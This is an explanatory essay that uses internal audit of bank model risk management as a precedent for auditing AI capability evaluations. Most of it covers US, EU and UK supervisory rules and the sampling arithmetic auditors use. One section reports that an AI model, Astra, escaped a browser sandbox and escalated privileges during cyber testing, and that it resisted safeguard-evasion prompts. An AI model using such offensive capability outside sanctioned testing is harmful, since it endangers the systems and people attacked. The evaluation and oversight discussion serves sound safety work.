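# Internal audit of bank model risk management as a precedent for auditing AI evaluations

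## Bank models, AI evaluations and the people who check them

Large banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, what to charge, and how much capital to keep against losses. Model risk management is the policies, people and controls a bank uses to limit the damage from models that are wrong or misused. Validators, specialists who had no part in building a model, test whether it works. Internal audit, a unit inside the bank that reports to the board of directors, examines whether model risk management as a whole, including the validators' work, is effective. It normally does this without rebuilding or retesting the models.

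AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, face a similar problem. Their staff test whether a new system could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and executives use the results to decide which protections the system needs before release. Since 2011, US banks have worked under official guidance on how to check measurements they produce themselves. AI developers have had much less time to work on this, so banks are a natural place to look for a precedent.

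### A default model, from developer to auditor

An imaginary bank lends to small companies. Its developers gather records of past loans, which show each borrower's debts, earnings and payment history, and whether the borrower later defaulted (stopped paying). They use these records to fit a formula that estimates a new applicant's probability of defaulting within a year. An applicant at 1% gets a loan on ordinary terms, while one at 8% is charged more or refused. The bank also adds up the probabilities across all its loans when it works out how much capital to hold.

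The formula is a bank model. US supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks, published the current definition in April 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance. It covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and generative AI, so it contains no instructions for AI developers.

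Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rest on wrong or misused model outputs. An output can be wrong because, for example, the developers fitted the formula only on boom years, when few companies failed, so every probability comes out too low. Misuse is harder to spot. Suppose the formula works well for companies with ten years of accounts, and lending managers start applying it to start-ups. The calculations are still correct, but the results mean very little. A bank can also start misusing a model without anyone deciding to use it differently. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC's) version of the 2011 text, warns that a change in market conditions or customer behaviour can carry a bank model outside the setting its developers had in mind.

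The developers hand the formula to the validators before the bank uses it. Validation is a critical test of whether a bank model works as intended and what its limits are. Validation has three parts.

One is conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. The validators read the developers' documentation, ask why the developers chose those variables, and compare the old loans with the loans the bank makes now. They also make small changes to the inputs. If a 1% change in reported earnings moves an applicant's estimate from 2% to 9%, the formula is unstable and someone needs to find out why.

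Monitoring begins once the bank model is in use. Staff check that the data still arrive complete, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that borrowers still resemble those in the records. Loosened lending standards are a particular danger because the bank can make many bad loans before the model's performance visibly declines. Staff also count overrides, cases where a loan officer rejects the model's answer. Under the 2011 guidance, the FDIC treated a high override rate as a frequent sign that the model needed revision.

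The remaining part is the comparison with outcomes. The best-known method is back-testing, in which validators compare forecasts with what happened over a period that the developers did not use to build the formula. Suppose the formula gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% probability of default. If it were right, the bank would expect about 200 defaults. If the defaults were also independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and the count would fall between roughly 173 and 227 in 95% of years. A count of 260 would then be strong evidence against the formula.

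But defaults are not independent. A recession hits thousands of companies together, so the reasonable range is wider than that, and how much wider is a matter of judgement. The choice of test also matters, because a test of ranking alone can miss large errors. If borrowers rated at 1% default at a rate of 2%, and borrowers rated at 4% default at a rate of 8%, the formula ranks them perfectly but understates every risk by half. A one-year forecast also takes a year to check. Even so, back-testing is the part of validation that a bank's own staff can least dispute, because it relies on whether borrowers actually paid.

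Suppose the validators find that the formula understates defaults among building firms. The lending managers will be unhappy, since higher probabilities mean fewer loans. Whether the bank corrects the formula depends on what supervisors call effective challenge, which means criticism by people with the expertise to find the fault, enough independence to report it, and the standing to get the bank model changed. A validator who lacks only the standing writes accurate reports that nobody acts on. The FDIC therefore suggested in the older guidance that a bank could demonstrate validators' influence by pointing to cases in which validation had led to a change. It did not expect the people who use a bank model to do the validators' work, because users seldom question a result that favours them.

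The bank may respond by correcting the formula, restricting its use, or rejecting it. The current guidance also lets the bank use a bank model before validation is complete when the need is urgent, provided that it adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The Federal Reserve accepts that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

The auditor comes last. According to the Federal Reserve, internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the bank's own policies. An auditor would not normally fit a rival formula or repeat the back-test from scratch. For the default formula, the auditor might start by checking whether the model inventory, the bank's full list of its models, includes the formula and its approved uses. The auditor might then check whether the validators finished before the first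 loan went out, whether they looked at building firms at all, and whether anyone acted on their findings.

### Three lines and a board

The standard name for the bank's division of labour is the three lines. The developers and lending managers are the first line, because they own the risk and manage it day to day. The second line, which includes the validators, oversees and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes the best-known version of the scheme. It reissued that version in July 2026 and kept the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

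The IIA gave a reason for having a third line even when the validators are independent of the developers. Its position paper, which preceded the 2026 statement, says that the second line is part of management and is never fully independent of it, whatever the organisation chart looks like. The validators at the imaginary bank did not build the formula, but they and the developers work under the same chief executive, whose results depend on lending.

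Internal audit is independent of management because it reports to the board. According to the IIA, the board oversees the hiring and firing of the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet that executive without managers present. The auditors make no management decisions and give no assurance on activities they recently ran. They also need free access to people and data, because an auditor who sees only what the validators choose to send will have little to report to the board.

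The three lines are widely used, but it is less certain how well they work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023), which also sketches how AI companies could adopt the scheme, cites a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of the financial institutions had adopted it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme as a whole helps organisations meet their risk objectives. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

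Critics whom Schuett reviews complain that second-line staff are often too close to the people who earn the profits, and often lack the skill to challenge them. They also argue that internal audit is only as good as the knowledge of the individuals who do it, and that several layers of checking can leave everyone believing that somebody else has looked. The bank precedent therefore offers long experience, with both successes and failures, but it is not a proven remedy. These criticisms do not show that the scheme fails, and controlled trials on whole organisations are hardly feasible.

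### A test of cyberattack ability

An AI model here means a trained AI system, such as a large language model. An AI developer uses evaluations to measure its AI model, much as a bank uses its model to measure borrowers. The nearest counterpart of the default formula is therefore the evaluation, not the AI model, though the shared word "model" can suggest otherwise.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, especially of abilities that could cause serious harm. Developers use these tests to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds in each area of concern. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during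 development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so these details may change.

An AI model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only the goal.

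In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether an AI model named Astra had got that far. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the testers ran it on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which an AI model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The testers worried about contamination, the possibility that test material had appeared in the model's training data, so they assembled a fresh set of 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

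Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It added monitoring that can halt unauthorised actions and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced cyber functions would go only to a small group of testers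 at first. The general release followed on September 3, alongside OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The result of such a test depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means trying to draw out an AI model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. An AI model that fails at a break-in after one plain request may succeed on the fiftieth attempt, or as soon as someone gives it a code debugger. OpenAI's policy is therefore to test a version of the AI model that rarely refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. Even then, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the AI model to do.

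Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. When Astra produces a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, it has shown that it can. But an AI model that produces nothing may lack the ability or may have been tested poorly, and a score of zero alone doesn't show which.

Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the AI model has crossed a threshold, using the scores and any other evidence, including evidence about how sound the tests were. It can ask for deeper testing or outside opinions. It then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

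### Who checks the measuring

The imaginary bank relies on default probabilities produced by its own staff when it lends money, and OpenAI relied largely on tests that its own staff designed or arranged when it chose the safeguards for Astra. Both organisations also stand to gain from low estimates. Lower default probabilities let the bank lend more on less capital, and a finding of lower capability lets OpenAI release a model earlier with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's finding on Astra went against its own interest, which counts in its favour. The finding is weaker evidence of what would happen if a half-hearted test found nothing, because there would then be no awkward result to act on.

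So someone other than the people who did the measuring has to check their work, and it is hard to decide how deeply that checker must look. The simplest check is to confirm that a policy exists and that the required report is on file with the right signatures. A report can pass that check and still be badly wrong, because the validators never examined the building firms or because the testers allowed the AI model only one attempt. An auditor who goes further can read the underlying records, or repeat a sample of the tests to see whether the results match, which auditors call re-performance. Rebuilding the whole measurement would be the most thorough check, but it takes scarce experts and a lot of time, and it turns the auditor into a second validator whose work someone would then have to check. US supervisors expect internal audit to stop short of that point, and banks and their supervisors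 have had to work out in practice how far short.

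## What supervisors ask internal audit to do

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the fullest US guidance on what internal auditors should do about bank models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, and it was the official US statement of those duties until it was replaced in April 2026. Its three paragraphs on internal audit contain about a dozen tasks. None of them requires the auditor to decide whether a model's estimate is right, such as a 2% default probability for a building firm.

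### The tasks of 2011

The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance gave auditors a general duty to assess whether a bank's model risk management worked, both for individual models and for all of them together. The combined risk is easy to neglect. For example, a bank's default formula, mortgage formula and recession forecasts might all rely on one estimate of future unemployment. Validators who test each model separately may pass all three, even though a bad estimate would make all three unreliable.

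Supervisors also gave internal audit more specific tasks, such as checking that the model inventory was accurate and complete. A good inventory listed each bank model's purpose, inputs, restrictions and responsible staff, along with the dates of past and planned validations. It included bank models still in development and those recently retired. The other checks depend heavily on this one because a bank model missing from the inventory has no validation date, so its validation can never be counted as overdue, and the bank's statistics on late validations look better as a result. Spreadsheets that business staff build for themselves are likely to be missing, and the agencies considered them particularly prone to error.

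Auditors also verified that the bank had acceptable policies and that model owners and control staff followed them. Because the policies themselves had to be acceptable, auditors could give a bank a bad report for a weak policy even if staff followed it exactly.

The auditor next used the records of use and validation to test whether validations happened on time. This was fairly clear-cut in 2011, because banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year. The auditor also had to check whether the bank had allowed for weaknesses in the validation. For instance, if the validators had no data on building firms in a recession, the bank might cap its lending to those firms until it had some. Temporary exceptions from validation were supposed to come with limits, such as a deadline for finishing the work, and an auditor would report an exception that had been renewed repeatedly.

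A separate task for auditors was to evaluate how the bank set limits on a model's use and how it monitored them. Of the auditors' checks, this one addresses misuse most directly. For example, a validator may have restricted a model to established companies, but the restriction does little good if the lending software accepts start-ups anyway.

Validation covers only the version of a bank model that the validators saw, so auditors also examined how the bank handled changes to it. They determined whether the bank had clearly documented its procedures for updates, and then tested whether staff followed them. The agencies expected banks to log every change to the computer code, and auditors could use that log in their tests. Auditors also checked that documentation met the bank's standards. The documentation was meant to let someone unfamiliar with a bank model understand how it worked and what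 its limits were.

Supervisors also asked auditors to assess the operational systems behind the bank models and evaluate the reliability of the data. This brought auditors closer to direct technical work than most of the other tasks on the list. A sound formula for predicting default will produce nonsense if one branch enters earnings in thousands of dollars and another in dollars, and reading validation reports might not reveal the error.

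The last task, which required the most judgement, was to evaluate the objectivity, competence and organisational standing of the main validators, to learn whether they had the right incentives to discover and report faults. Effective challenge depends on these qualities, and elsewhere in the guidance the agencies gave more specific signs of them, such as the authority to take a finding to more senior people and pay tied to the quality of the validations. Auditors were to review outside consultants' validation work as rigorously as the bank's own.

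### Why auditors do not validate

Two rules separated auditors from validators. Internal audit was to evaluate whether model risk management was comprehensive, rigorous and effective, not to duplicate it. Any audit staff who did validation work were to take no part in assessing the overall framework.

The agencies gave no explicit reason for either rule, but part of the reasoning appears in the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, issued in January 2013 for institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Under that statement, an auditor may recommend standards for controls, or review a procedure before managers introduce it, but may not be responsible for designing or operating the controls. Validation is itself a control, so an auditor who validates the default formula has helped to operate what the audit is supposed to judge.

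A second reason is that validation and audit have different purposes. An auditor who refitted the formula might discover that it understates defaults among building firms. That would be useful, but it would not show why the validators missed the problem, or whether they had missed similar problems in the bank's other models. To find that out, the auditor needs to know who chose the scope of the validation, what data the validators asked for and did not get, and what happened the last time one of them objected.

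Validators also have less reason to be thorough if they know that a second team will repeat every test. The critics in Schuett's review saw this danger in having several layers of checking.

Under the 2011 passage, auditors had to test change procedures and evaluate data. The agencies also wanted them to know enough about modelling concepts, and how particular business lines used them, to tell whether the validators' work was rigorous. These expectations make it hard to read the rule against duplication as permission for a shallow audit that only confirms that a validation report exists. The rule prohibited a second validation department but left unclear how many of the validators' tests an auditor might sensibly repeat.

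The rule barring auditors who validated models from assessing the framework also applied only to individuals, not to their departments. An audit department could lend its one skilled modeller to the validators, as long as a colleague assessed the framework. That colleague would then be assessing work done partly by someone under the same chief audit executive, which is only slightly better than assessing one's own work.

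The people best able to question validators are often former validators or developers. But the Federal Reserve's 2013 policy kept auditors recruited from inside the bank from auditing their previous activities for their first year in audit, so the department's most knowledgeable recruit may be unable to audit the work they know best during that year.

### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and cut the passage on internal audit to two sentences. The new passage keeps the rule against duplication, with the word "generally" added, but drops most of the tasks.

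| Subject | Federal Reserve, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether audit takes part | Internal audit should assess the framework | Applies "in cases where internal audit is part of" the bank's practices |
| Yardstick | Comprehensive, rigorous and effective practices; acceptable policies; the guidance itself | Rigorous and effective practices; the bank's related policies |
| Inventory | Auditors assess accuracy and completeness | Common industry practice; no task for auditors |
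| Timing of validation | Review of each bank model at least yearly; auditors verify timeliness | Timing varies with the bank model; no task for auditors |
| Validators | Auditors evaluate objectivity, competence and standing | Validation depends on rigour more than on organisational structure; no task for auditors |
| Data and systems | Auditors evaluate both | No task for auditors |
| Auditors who validate | No part in assessing the framework | No rule |
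| Audit findings | Go to the board or its delegate | No rule |

The opening condition, which the 2011 text did not contain, is the oddest change. Read literally, it allows a large bank's internal auditors to have no role in model risk management. The agencies may have meant only to acknowledge that arrangements differ, and a large bank would have trouble explaining such a gap to its board.

The new guidance also carries less force. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. This was partly true before April 2026, because the agencies had adopted general rules in 2021 that limit what examiners may do with any guidance. A footnote cites those rules and adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an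 incomplete inventory therefore has to show that it endangers the bank or breaks a law, not just that it departs from the guidance.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded a more detailed text, the 2021 "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook. The booklet was the OCC's manual for its own examiners.

The new guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them novel and fast-changing. It still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates default probabilities, but not a large language model that drafts the credit memo. The agencies leave each bank to choose controls for the excluded systems through its own risk management and governance.

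The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and on banks' use of AI in particular. It does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on November 4 without the other agencies, introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI in general, so the framework covers customer-service assistants as well as more advanced systems.

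The OCC (2026) framework has sixteen components, one of which is internal audit and independent challenge. It groups that component with testing and documentation under assurance, meaning evidence that controls continue to work. It also suggests that examiners classify risk by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given the system, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced AI model that only helps staff write drafts. This is also a sensible principle for an auditor with limited time.

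However, the framework creates neither supervisory expectations nor enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework concerns banks that use AI, not the companies that train AI models.

### How often, and by whom

Neither version of the US guidance on bank models specified how often internal audits should take place. For the frequency, banks had to turn to the Federal Reserve's 2013 policy statement. The April 2026 changes left that statement in place, because the letter that introduced the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supersedes only the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems.

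The 2013 statement covers internal audit in general and has no separate passage on bank models. But it asks auditors to analyse all critical risk-management functions, and it would be hard to leave out model risk management at a bank that uses models to set prices and capital. Banks with fixed audit cycles commonly audited everything within three or four years, and the Federal Reserve wanted high-risk areas audited at least every 12 to 18 months. A footnote warns that a bank could unintentionally miss this target if its auditors group a high-risk model under a low-risk business unit, because the model would then be audited on the unit's four-year cycle.

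The statement is more specific about auditors' skills than the guidance on bank models is. The head of audit should look for gaps in the staff's knowledge at least once a year and fill them by hiring, training, rotation or outside help. Auditors generally receive at least forty hours of training a year. That is not enough to make an accountant a statistician, so hiring and outside help probably matter more than training for auditing bank models.

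It also goes further on what auditors should do after a finding. When managers report that they have fixed a serious problem, the auditors should test the fix for long enough to see whether it lasts before closing the issue. After a large loss or a fraud, they should make sure that management works out what went wrong, and sometimes carry out their own inquiry. If controls in a line of business are inadequate, they may recommend that the bank restrict that business until it has fixed the controls.

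The statement had force because examiners adjusted their own work to the quality of a bank's internal audit. Federal Reserve examiners judge internal audit to be either effective or ineffective, and they rely on it only if it is effective. In that case they may use its recent work and reduce their own testing, though they consider doing additional testing in high-risk areas. A bank with good auditors could therefore expect a lighter examination, which gave its managers a self-interested reason to pay for them.

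That arrangement works only while examiners keep checking the auditors. A month before the new guidance appeared, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers were warning that the United States was substituting auditors for supervisors, and that this could compromise the auditors' independence. An auditor who knows the supervisor will read the file has some protection against a manager who wants a softer finding.

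### Binding rules in the EU, expectations in the UK

In the European Union, a bank may, with its supervisor's permission, use its own estimates of credit risk to calculate how much capital it must hold. *Article 191 Internal Audit* of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires internal audit or a comparable independent unit to review the rating systems used for these estimates, and how the bank operates them, at least once a year.

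The review covers several estimates besides the probability of default. One is the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. If the probability is 2%, that share is 40% and the loan is €1 million, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × €1,000,000 = €8,000. An auditor who examined only the probability could miss an equally large error in the share lost. The review also covers the conversion factor, an estimate of how much of an unused credit line a borrower will have drawn by the time of default.

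The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) requires internal auditors to look every year at all of a bank's rating systems, the unit that controls credit risk, credit approval and the validators. The auditors then choose which areas need a detailed review of compliance with the legal requirements. Reviewing every rating system thoroughly each year would be very demanding at a bank with dozens of them. The Commission wanted auditors to concentrate on the riskiest areas and thought some flexibility important for banks with many systems.

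The regulation lists what supervisors must verify, including checks on a bank's internal audit unit. They examine the unit's yearly plan, manuals, work programmes and findings, and whether managers have acted on its recommendations. They also check that it has adequate resources and experienced, qualified staff, in proportion to the complexity of the rating systems. Before a bank gets permission to use its own estimates, it must have used broadly compliant rating systems for at least three years and have validation and audit reports that show this.

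The European Commission's independence rules are stricter than the US agencies' about involvement in the work being audited. The audit unit may not take part in any aspect of operating the rating systems it reviews, whereas the 2011 US guidance applied that separation only to individual auditors. The Commission is less strict about reporting lines. It has the unit report directly to senior management and give the board enough information, while the Federal Reserve's 2013 policy has the head of audit answer to the board's audit committee on audit matters.

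Unlike the American texts, the EU rules on validators require more of internal audit where the reporting structure gives validators less independence. If the validators and the unit that controls credit risk report to different senior managers, supervisors check the validators' resources and pay. If both report to the same manager, supervisors also check for undue influence on the validators' conclusions and for delay in correcting faults, and internal audit must regularly assess all of these points. The same applies where there is no separate validation unit, an arrangement that the largest, systemically important banks are not allowed to use.

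The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it interprets these rules in its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025 and updated in June 2026. The guide is not law, but banks that want their formulas approved will read it carefully. The ECB treats the yearly exercise in much the same way, as a general risk assessment that leads to deeper work where the auditors find reason for it.

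The UK's approach falls between the EU's legal duties and the new American principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out principles for banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. These principles are expectations without the force of statute, but they cover all the models such a bank uses, which makes them broader than Article 191. Auditors should assess the framework periodically, though no interval is fixed, and look at each stage of a model's life. They should also verify that validators have the expertise, standing and incentives to be critical, which is close to the American list of 2011.

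### Whether to write the duties down

The US agencies defend their shorter text by pointing out that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another that has different risks or uses the same formula for a different purpose. The Federal Reserve cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry. Under the new approach, a bank may decide that some of its models are immaterial and do little more than identify them and watch for changes.

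There is some evidence that people came to read the old guidance more strictly than regulators intended. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that nothing in it required them to validate every bank model annually, which suggests that some had thought it did. Long lists of requirements can also make audits less effective. Paperwork for a trivial bank model leaves auditors less time for the formula that predicts loan defaults, and an auditor with twelve boxes to tick may tick them all without asking whether the validators are any good.

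The opposing argument is that auditors now have less authority behind their findings. If an auditor had found thirty unlisted models in a profitable trading unit in 2011, the auditor could have cited the sentence on complete inventories, and a manager who objected would have been disputing Federal Reserve guidance. In 2026 the auditor must argue that the omission makes the bank's practices less than rigorous and effective, or that it breaks the bank's own policy. Management usually drafts that policy, and if it doesn't cover the trading unit's spreadsheets, the auditor is left with the first argument, which is the auditor's opinion against that of a manager who earns the bank a lot of money.

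Others have raised wider objections to lighter supervision. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. She is concerned about oversight of AI-related risks at banks rather than audit duties, but the two are connected because an auditor's standing inside a bank depends partly on what the supervisor might do next.

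It is too early to tell which side is right about results. The new guidance is less than eight months old, and detailed duties don't guarantee good results, since the ECB found many faults when it reviewed internal models at banks already subject to the yearly rule. Still, the case for tailoring supports varying the depth of an audit more than it supports dropping the duty to audit. The EU rules show that a supervisor can keep the duty and leave the depth flexible, because they require auditors to give every rating system some attention each year but let them decide which ones to examine closely. The American agencies relaxed both the duty and the expected depth in April 2026.

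## How auditors examine bank models without rebuilding them

Banks seldom publish their internal audit reports, but two manuals describe the work in enough detail to follow an audit from the plan to the board meeting. They are the IIA's *Auditing Model Risk Management*, a practice guide from March 2018 with several pages of checklists, and the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners. The IIA's guide was never compulsory and the OCC has withdrawn its handbook, but both are still useful because the practical problems remain. For example, auditors at a bank with 300 models in its inventory would have too little time to examine them all, and they couldn't assume that the inventory was complete.

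### Choosing where to look

The auditors begin by collecting the bank's policies, its model inventory, recent validation reports and the findings of earlier audits and examinations. They also interview developers and validators, who often know which bank models are fragile. They use this information to list what could go wrong, such as a mistake in a formula, corrupted input data, or the use of a bank model for the wrong purpose. They rate each risk by its likelihood and the harm it would do, then plot the ratings on a coloured grid with the worst risks in red.

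The IIA recommends the grid but warns that it makes likelihood and impact look equally important. Suppose an error in the default formula is unlikely but would misprice every loan to a small company, while the bank's forecast of branch visits is wrong most months but does little harm. The grid could give both the same colour. The auditors should put the default formula first, because impact usually matters more. The grid also doesn't show connections between models, such as reliance on the same unemployment forecast.

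The auditors make these first ratings without considering the bank's controls. They then identify which controls limit each risk and concentrate on the areas where the most risk remains.

Auditors can start from the bank's own risk ratings but should treat them with some suspicion. Banks usually validate low-rated models less often, so a team that wants less scrutiny has a reason to understate its models' risk. The IIA therefore asks auditors to apply the bank's rating criteria themselves and compare the results with the ratings in the model inventory. If many models have low ratings, the auditors also check whether anyone has assessed their combined risk.

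The IIA would have the most experienced auditors review the validation work and leave policies, training records and board minutes to people who know less about modelling. If nobody in the department can follow the validators' mathematics, the head of audit can hire an outside expert but remains responsible for the conclusions. The IIA suggests checking the expert's work by recalculating some results or by asking another expert whether the conclusions are reasonable. Recalculation is difficult for a department that hired the expert because it lacked the skill, so asking a second expert may be the better safeguard.

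### Finding bank models that nobody listed

To find bank models missing from the inventory, auditors have to start from something else the bank produces and work backwards, because a sample from the inventory contains only models already listed. The IIA describes one way to do this, using a map that connects each line of the financial statements to the bank models behind it. If management keeps such a map, the auditors get a copy and check whether it is reasonable. They might notice, for example, that the balance sheet includes $400 million set aside for bad loans but the map shows no bank model behind that figure. Someone must have calculated the figure, so a bank model may be missing from the inventory. The same approach works with the papers that go to the credit committee each month.

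The auditors also sample tools that staff have classified as non-models, because non-models are exempt from validation. A spreadsheet that uses ten years of repayment records to forecast how many customers will repay early is probably a model, while one that only adds up branch costs is not. This check has become more important since April 2026, because the new guidance excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, which gives staff another reason to describe a spreadsheet as simple.

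Some banks require the head of each business line to certify that its list of models is complete. The auditors sample business lines to see whether each head signed. A signature makes someone responsible for the list, but it does not prove that the person checked it.

Auditors test the inventory's accuracy by comparing its entries with what they learn about each bank model during the rest of the audit. The OCC suggested more than twenty items that an entry might include, such as restrictions on use, manual adjustments to the output, and whether the bank model feeds another. The IIA wants auditors to confirm that no field is blank. A blank under "restrictions" could mean that the validators set none or that nobody asked them.

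The Federal Reserve has also had trouble keeping inventories of its models. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog, did much the same job as a bank's internal audit department when it examined how staff validated the models they use to test whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The OIG's report, *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), found that the inventory lacked several items that the Federal Reserve's own 2011 guidance required or considered useful. It recommended that the Federal Reserve decide who should maintain the inventory and how often to update it. The Federal Reserve OIG (2022) later looked at other models used in bank supervision and recommended that staff develop a comprehensive inventory of the most important ones.

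### How many files to open

Each bank model should have a validation file containing the validators' report, their test results and their correspondence with the developers. Auditors can't read 300 of these files closely, so they draw a sample. They first have to define a defect as something a file either has or does not have. For example, they might count a file as defective if the validators never compared the model's forecasts with outcomes.

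Suppose a share p of all the files is defective. A file picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n files are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one defect is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 10% of the files are defective, a sample of 25 will include at least one defective file with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. If only 2% are defective, the probability falls to 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. A clean sample of 25 is therefore good evidence that the defect is not widespread, but a sample of that size can easily miss a rare defect. Among 300 bank models, a 2% rate means that six have defective files, and the default formula could be one of them.

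The auditors can also use the formula to calculate how many files they need. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for examiners, gives the sample size as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), where C is the confidence the auditors want and p is now the highest defect rate they are willing to leave undetected. If a random sample of this size contains no defects, they can conclude with confidence C that the true rate is below p. The booklet was not on the list of documents that the OCC withdrew in April 2026.

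| Defect rate to rule out | Files for 90% confidence | Files for 95% confidence | Files for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

If exactly three of the imaginary bank's 300 files (1%) were defective, auditors would need to sample about 190 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. That is far more than most audit teams could manage. The formula gives a higher figure, 299, because it treats the population as very large.

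A single defect weakens the conclusion considerably. One defect in 29 files is a rate of about 3%, but the auditors can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 15%. They also must not respond by raising the defect rate they will tolerate. The OCC told its examiners to set both the tolerable defect rate and the confidence level before choosing the files.

This arithmetic works only if the auditors choose at random. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners pick 24 loans from a group of 100, deliberately including all those most likely to be misclassified, and find that the bank has misclassified five. They can report that result, but they can't conclude that the bank misclassified 21% of the whole group. Picking suspicious cases is still a good way to find faults. An audit team can do both by reading the files for the 20 riskiest bank models and taking a random sample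 of the other 280.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every defect they see. If 10% of the files are defective but the auditors notice only half of the defects, the effective rate is 5%, and the chance of finding anything in a sample of 25 drops from 93% to 72%. If nobody on the team knows enough statistics to recognise a certain kind of mistake, even reading all 300 files will not reveal it.

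### Following an objection to its end

Auditors check the validators' files to confirm that they examined the bank model's inputs, calculations and reports, and did more work on riskier models. The IIA wants evidence that the validators ran their own tests of the developers' choices rather than just reading the developers' explanation. It also expects a file to be detailed enough for an outsider to understand what the validators did.

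The auditors then trace what happened to each of the validators' objections. Suppose the validators wrote in March that the bank's formula for predicting defaults understated them among construction firms. The auditors check that the bank's log of problems records the objection, its severity, the person responsible for fixing it and a deadline. They find that the developers changed the formula in June, that the validators retested it in July, and that the log now lists the problem as closed.

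A careful auditor also confirms that the code in use is the code the developers tested and the validators reviewed, a check on the IIA's list. If the lending software is still running the March version, the bank is still underestimating defaults among building firms, even though its paperwork is in order. Auditors can also pick a change from the code log and ask whether the validators saw it.

Sometimes the bank accepts a weakness and compensates for it. It might add two percentage points to the formula's estimate for every building firm until the developers have better data. The auditors then need to check some recent loans to building firms to see whether staff added the two points.

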